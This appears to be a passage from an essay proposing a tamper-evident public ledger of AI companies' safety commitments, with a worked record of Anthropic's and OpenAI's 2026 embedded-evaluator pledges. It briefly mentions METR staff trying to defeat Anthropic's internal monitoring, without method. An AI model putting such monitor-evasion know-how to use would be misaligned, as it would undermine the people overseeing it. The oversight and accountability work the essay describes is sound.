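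An ordinary change monitor compares each page with its previous version. The keeper of a ledger can also search the newest copy for every sentence recorded in the ledger. If a sentence is missing, a person checks whether the company moved, reworded or dropped it. This search would have caught Anthropic's change from publishing safety documents with each new model to publishing them with each new model family. But it would miss a new exception elsewhere on the page, so the keeper needs both methods.

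A ledger would need to record both when a new version of a commitment appears and when it takes effect, because an entry with only one date would be wrong about either the old version or the new one. For example, on 9 October 2026, ConductAtlas logged a revised Anthropic usage policy that would take effect on 12 November. For almost five weeks, readers could find the new rules while the old ones still applied.

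ConductAtlas also rates the severity of each change, but for business customers. It gave a "High" rating to Mistral's removal of a 30-day period in which customers could object to new terms. A safety ledger would need its own criteria, such as whether a change removes a deadline, adds an exception or weakens "will" to "may".

### Changing a status and correcting mistakes

Seven labels would cover most cases:

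| Status | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Not yet due | The deadline is in the future, or there is no sign that the condition has occurred |
| Being kept | The promise is continuing, and recent evidence meets the test |
| Kept | The promise was to do something once, and the evidence meets the test |
| Partly kept | The evidence meets some parts of the test |
| No evidence found | Two people searched and found nothing sufficient |
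| Broken | There is positive evidence that the company did something else |
| Withdrawn | The company removed or replaced the promise |

The keeper of the ledger should not mark a commitment "broken" just because a search finds no evidence that the company kept it, unless the company promised to publish something and the deadline has passed. Even then, the keeper should first ask the company for a link.

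Two people should judge each change of status separately, because the researchers who scored the White House pledge initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their marks. If the two can't agree, the record should show both views and list the status as disputed. The keeper should also give the company a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to respond before marking a promise as broken.

The ledger would record every change as a new entry with the date, the evidence and the names of the people who decided. The earlier status would stay visible. Otherwise, if a company broke a promise in March and deleted it in April, a single label of "withdrawn" would hide the breach.

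The keeper will also make mistakes. When correcting one, the keeper should explain what was wrong, how long it was wrong and who noticed, and readers should be able to tell the correction apart from a change by the company. If the keeper copied "will" as "may" and later fixes the error, the history must not make it look as if the company strengthened its promise.

### Showing that nobody rewrote old entries

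Readers might still suspect the keeper of quietly altering an old snapshot or verdict. To let them check, the keeper would combine the hashes of all the files into one and give that hash to other people. Storing a hash beside each file wouldn't be enough, since a dishonest keeper could replace both.

The usual method is a Merkle tree. For a log of eight snapshots, it works like this:

1. A program computes a hash of each snapshot, which gives eight hashes.
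2. It joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It repeats this to get two hashes, and then one, called the root.
4. The keeper publishes the root, and outsiders save it with the date.

Changing a single letter in a snapshot changes its hash and every hash above it, up to the root. The root then no longer matches the copy that outsiders saved.

A reader can check one snapshot without downloading the others. To check the third of the eight, they compute its hash and get three more from the keeper: the hash of the fourth snapshot, the combined hash of the first two and the combined hash of the last four. They hash these together in order and compare the result with the published root. With a good hash function, no one can feasibly find a false set of hashes that gives the same root.

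The proof stays short as the log grows, because doubling the number of snapshots adds only one hash. A log of a million snapshots needs about 20 hashes, since 20 doublings give 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 640 bytes.

Certificate Transparency already uses this design on a much larger scale. Its public logs record the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Site owners can search the logs for certificates that someone obtained in their name without permission. The logs can also produce a second kind of proof, showing that a newer tree contains every entry from an older one in the same order, with new entries only at the end. A ledger of commitments would need this proof too, because otherwise its keeper could remove an embarrassing entry and publish a new root.

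The keeper could still cheat by showing different roots to different people. To prevent this, several outsiders who don't depend on the keeper should save each root and compare their copies. A university library, a newspaper and one of the companies in the ledger would make a good group, since they are unlikely to collude.

A small ledger could start with a plain list of its snapshots' hashes. If it saved ten pages a day from each of 20 companies, it would have 73,000 snapshots after a year, and the list would take about 2.3 megabytes, which anyone could download. At that rate the ledger would take almost 14 years to reach a million snapshots, so it could add the tree later, but it should save the hashes with outsiders from the first day.

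A valid proof shows that a copy hasn't changed since the keeper logged it, but not that the keeper captured the page correctly or that the company kept its promise. ConductAtlas, for example, saved an OpenAI page with a loading indicator in the text, and a hash would have confirmed only that this flawed copy was unchanged.

A log can only partly verify a copy's date. If an outsider saved a root on 1 March, everything under it existed by 1 March, but some of it could be much older. A root saved in November 2024 would have exposed the misdated copy of Anthropic's commitments page, because text from 2025 could not have been under it. But a log would not have shown that the copy of METR's index dated November 2025 was probably months old. Showing that would still require an independent capture from the same week.

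### Estimating how much is missing

None of this helps with promises the keeper never found. The keeper can estimate how many there are by having two people search separately and checking how much their results overlap. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

Suppose that one searcher finds 60 commitments, a second finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. These numbers are invented. The first searcher found 40 of the second's 50, which suggests that they find about 80% of what exists. If their 60 commitments are 80% of the total, the total is 75. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

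60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Together the searchers found 70 different commitments (60 + 50 − 40), or 93% of the estimated total. About five would be missing.

This is reliable only if the searches are independent and every commitment is about equally easy to find. In practice, both people will probably find the White House pledge, and neither may find a promise in the middle of a podcast. Suppose both searchers find all 40 commitments on well-known pages, and their remaining finds, 20 by one and 10 by the other, don't overlap. The formula would divide by zero for these harder-to-find commitments, so it can't put an upper limit on how many exist.

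A common adjustment for small samples adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. For the harder commitments, this gives 21 × 11 / 1 − 1 = 230. The total would then be 270, and the searchers would have found only 26% of them. This estimate is very uncertain, but it uses the same lists that gave 93%, so the easy items may make the ledger look much more complete than it is.

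The keeper should therefore make separate estimates for joint pledges, safety frameworks and single promises. The searchers also have to count in the same unit, because lists with different units can't be matched. Anthropic's commitments page, for example, had eight sets of pledges or 72 promises, depending on the unit. The searchers shouldn't divide the sources between them. If one read company websites and the other read interviews, their lists would overlap less and the ledger would look less complete than it is.

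### A real record: embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. Each promise needs its own record because the companies used different words and have done different things.

Amodei's essay proposes that each leading developer give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The team would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He adds, "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now." The essay is dated only "September 2026", but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, wrote on Monday 14 September that it had gone up on Saturday the 12th.

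Altman made OpenAI's promise on X the same day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier", but that is not a promise to admit anyone. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* paraphrases the commitment, saying that OpenAI would adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access. The ledger's keeper should copy the exact words from the post, because "employee-like" leaves more room for exceptions than "employee-level". Journalists have already blurred the two, as in NDTV's headline *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which applies the stronger term to Anthropic.

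There is no accepted definition of either term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found no common framework for describing the types and levels of access that evaluators get, and proposed one for tests of dangerous capabilities. They also pointed out that evaluators often have limited access to models, limited information and little time. A keeper would have to write a test from the wording of the pledge, such as:

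1. Outside evaluators are working inside the company.
2. Their access is continuing, with no fixed end.
3. They can see what a relevant employee could see, and talk to staff.
4. Their work covers training as well as finished models.
5. They check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents.

Anthropic clearly meets the first part of the pledge, since METR's team of six had begun to receive access by the time of Anthropic's October update. NDTV reports that the team can use internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This is a fair interpretation of "employee-like", since few employees can see everything. But the team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Not seeing the design could make it harder to assess training, which the pledge names.

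METR has fairly strong publication rights. It doesn't need approval to publish, and it can publicly question Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they hide. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. The ledger's keeper should therefore count METR as evidence for the pledge, but not treat every outside reviewer that Anthropic names as an embedded evaluator.

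It is less clear what the embedded team has found. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but its list of publications to 5 November doesn't show which work, if any, came from the new access. Before the pledge, METR had already reviewed three earlier Anthropic risk reports and, in March 2026, described how a staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Without this history, a reader could easily mistake an existing practice for a result of the pledge.

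Outside observers disagree about whether Anthropic has honoured its commitment. In October, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* judged that it had. In early December, Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called it an excellent commitment but wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was delivering the full promise of employee-like access. They differ partly because they apply different tests. The Italian article is right that Anthropic gave evaluators access, while Mowshowitz is asking how much those evaluators can see.

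OpenAI's evidence came later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models during training. OpenAI's programme may be at least as good as Anthropic's on the fourth part of the test.

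The OpenAI pilot does worse on time and on access to people. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot lasts six weeks, so it is hard to call ongoing unless OpenAI extends it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

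OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It is right about the lack of standards, but Altman himself compared assessors to employees, and employees don't usually need approval to talk to most of their colleagues.

OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House accord of 29 September rather than to Altman's post. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors. He thinks it plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of what Altman promised. A ledger should link the same evidence to both commitments and give each its own status, so that readers can still see the stronger promise when only the weaker one has been kept.

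By early December 2026, the two records would look like this, with invented identifiers:

| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 0001 | 0002 |
| Exact words | "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" | To be copied from Altman's post |
| Speaker | Dario Amodei; the company confirmed it in October | Sam Altman |
| Date | 12 September 2026, with effect "now" | 12 September 2026 |
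| Source | Amodei's personal website | X |
| Snapshot | The essay and its hash, with a second copy in a web archive | The post and its hash, with a second copy in a web archive |
| Conditions | None | None reported |
| Due date | None for completion | None reported |
| Test of fulfilment | The five parts above | The same five, with "employee-level" in the third |
| Status | Partly kept, disputed | Partly kept, disputed |
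| Evidence | For: Anthropic, NDTV. Against: Mowshowitz | For: OpenAI, ITPro. Against: NPR, Mowshowitz |
| Company reply | To be requested, on the excluded information | No standards exist yet, and access should deepen |

The two companies have the same status, although Anthropic has gone further on access to information and on duration. The result for each part of the test should appear beside the label so that readers can see this difference. "Broken" would be too strong for OpenAI, because Altman apparently set no deadline and the company says that this is a first phase. A keeper could set a review date, such as 12 March 2027, six months after the promise. If the pilots had ended by then without a replacement, the case for "broken" would be much stronger.

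### Objections to a ledger

A ledger could make the companies that promise the most look worst, because a company with 72 promises has many chances to break one and a company with none has a clean record. After Amodei's essay, Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right", so xAI has no matching pledge to break. The keeper can reduce this problem by listing subjects as well as promises, and writing "no commitment found" beside a company's name when it finds no promise on a subject. The keeper should also avoid ranking companies by their number of broken promises.

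Some companies might still promise less. But AI Lab Watch argued that publicity also has benefits for them, because announcing a good practice can earn a company credit and encourage others to copy it. Altman's promise, made on the same day as Amodei's, is an example. It is hard to know which effect would be larger. The study of climate targets found that companies that missed their targets suffered little for it, which gives some reason to think that companies would not fear a ledger much.

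The incentive to use vague wording is harder to remove. Nobody can prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" steps, so a careful lawyer would prefer that word to a number. The ledger's keeper can mark such promises "no workable test", publish the share of each company's promises marked this way, and ask the company what it meant and record the answer. These measures would only partly offset the incentive, because a company may prefer an entry for vagueness to one for a broken promise.

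Another objection, which is largely correct, is that a ledger records what companies publish and not what they do. Amodei concedes in a passage Ball quotes that, even with model cards and risk reports of hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A ledger built from those documents would have the same gaps. Embedded evaluators could help, because according to Amodei they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. Their findings would be much better evidence than a company's own account, but someone would still have to connect each finding to the promise it concerns, and a ledger is useful for that.

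The ledger would also take work to maintain. The researchers who screened three developers' statements on governance spent nine hours, or three per company. At that rate, one search on one subject for the 20 Seoul signatories would take 60 hours, before anyone wrote a test or checked the evidence. Saving pages takes little work by comparison. There is money for work on AI risk, as METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But donors may prefer to fund new research rather than the maintenance of a list, and AI Lab Watch ended when its author stopped working on it.

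A ledger could follow ConductAtlas and charge for alerts while keeping its archive free, though paying customers might lead it to favour the subjects they care about. The keeper should plan for the money to run out, whoever provides it. Each record should show when someone last checked it, and anyone should be able to download the whole ledger and continue it elsewhere. Starting with only joint pledges and promises with due dates would make the work manageable for one part-time person.

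Finally, the keeper may be partisan. The Midas Project campaigns against some of the companies it monitors, while a keeper that depends on a company's goodwill could be biased in that company's favor. METR would be a natural choice because it already runs an index, but it now works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies it would have to judge. With snapshots, tests written in advance and company replies, readers can check a verdict without trusting the keeper.

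These measures don't reveal which promises a keeper chose to leave out. A keeper who dislikes one company could search its website every day and rarely check its rival's. Separate completeness estimates for each company would help expose this bias, if the keeper didn't choose the second searcher.
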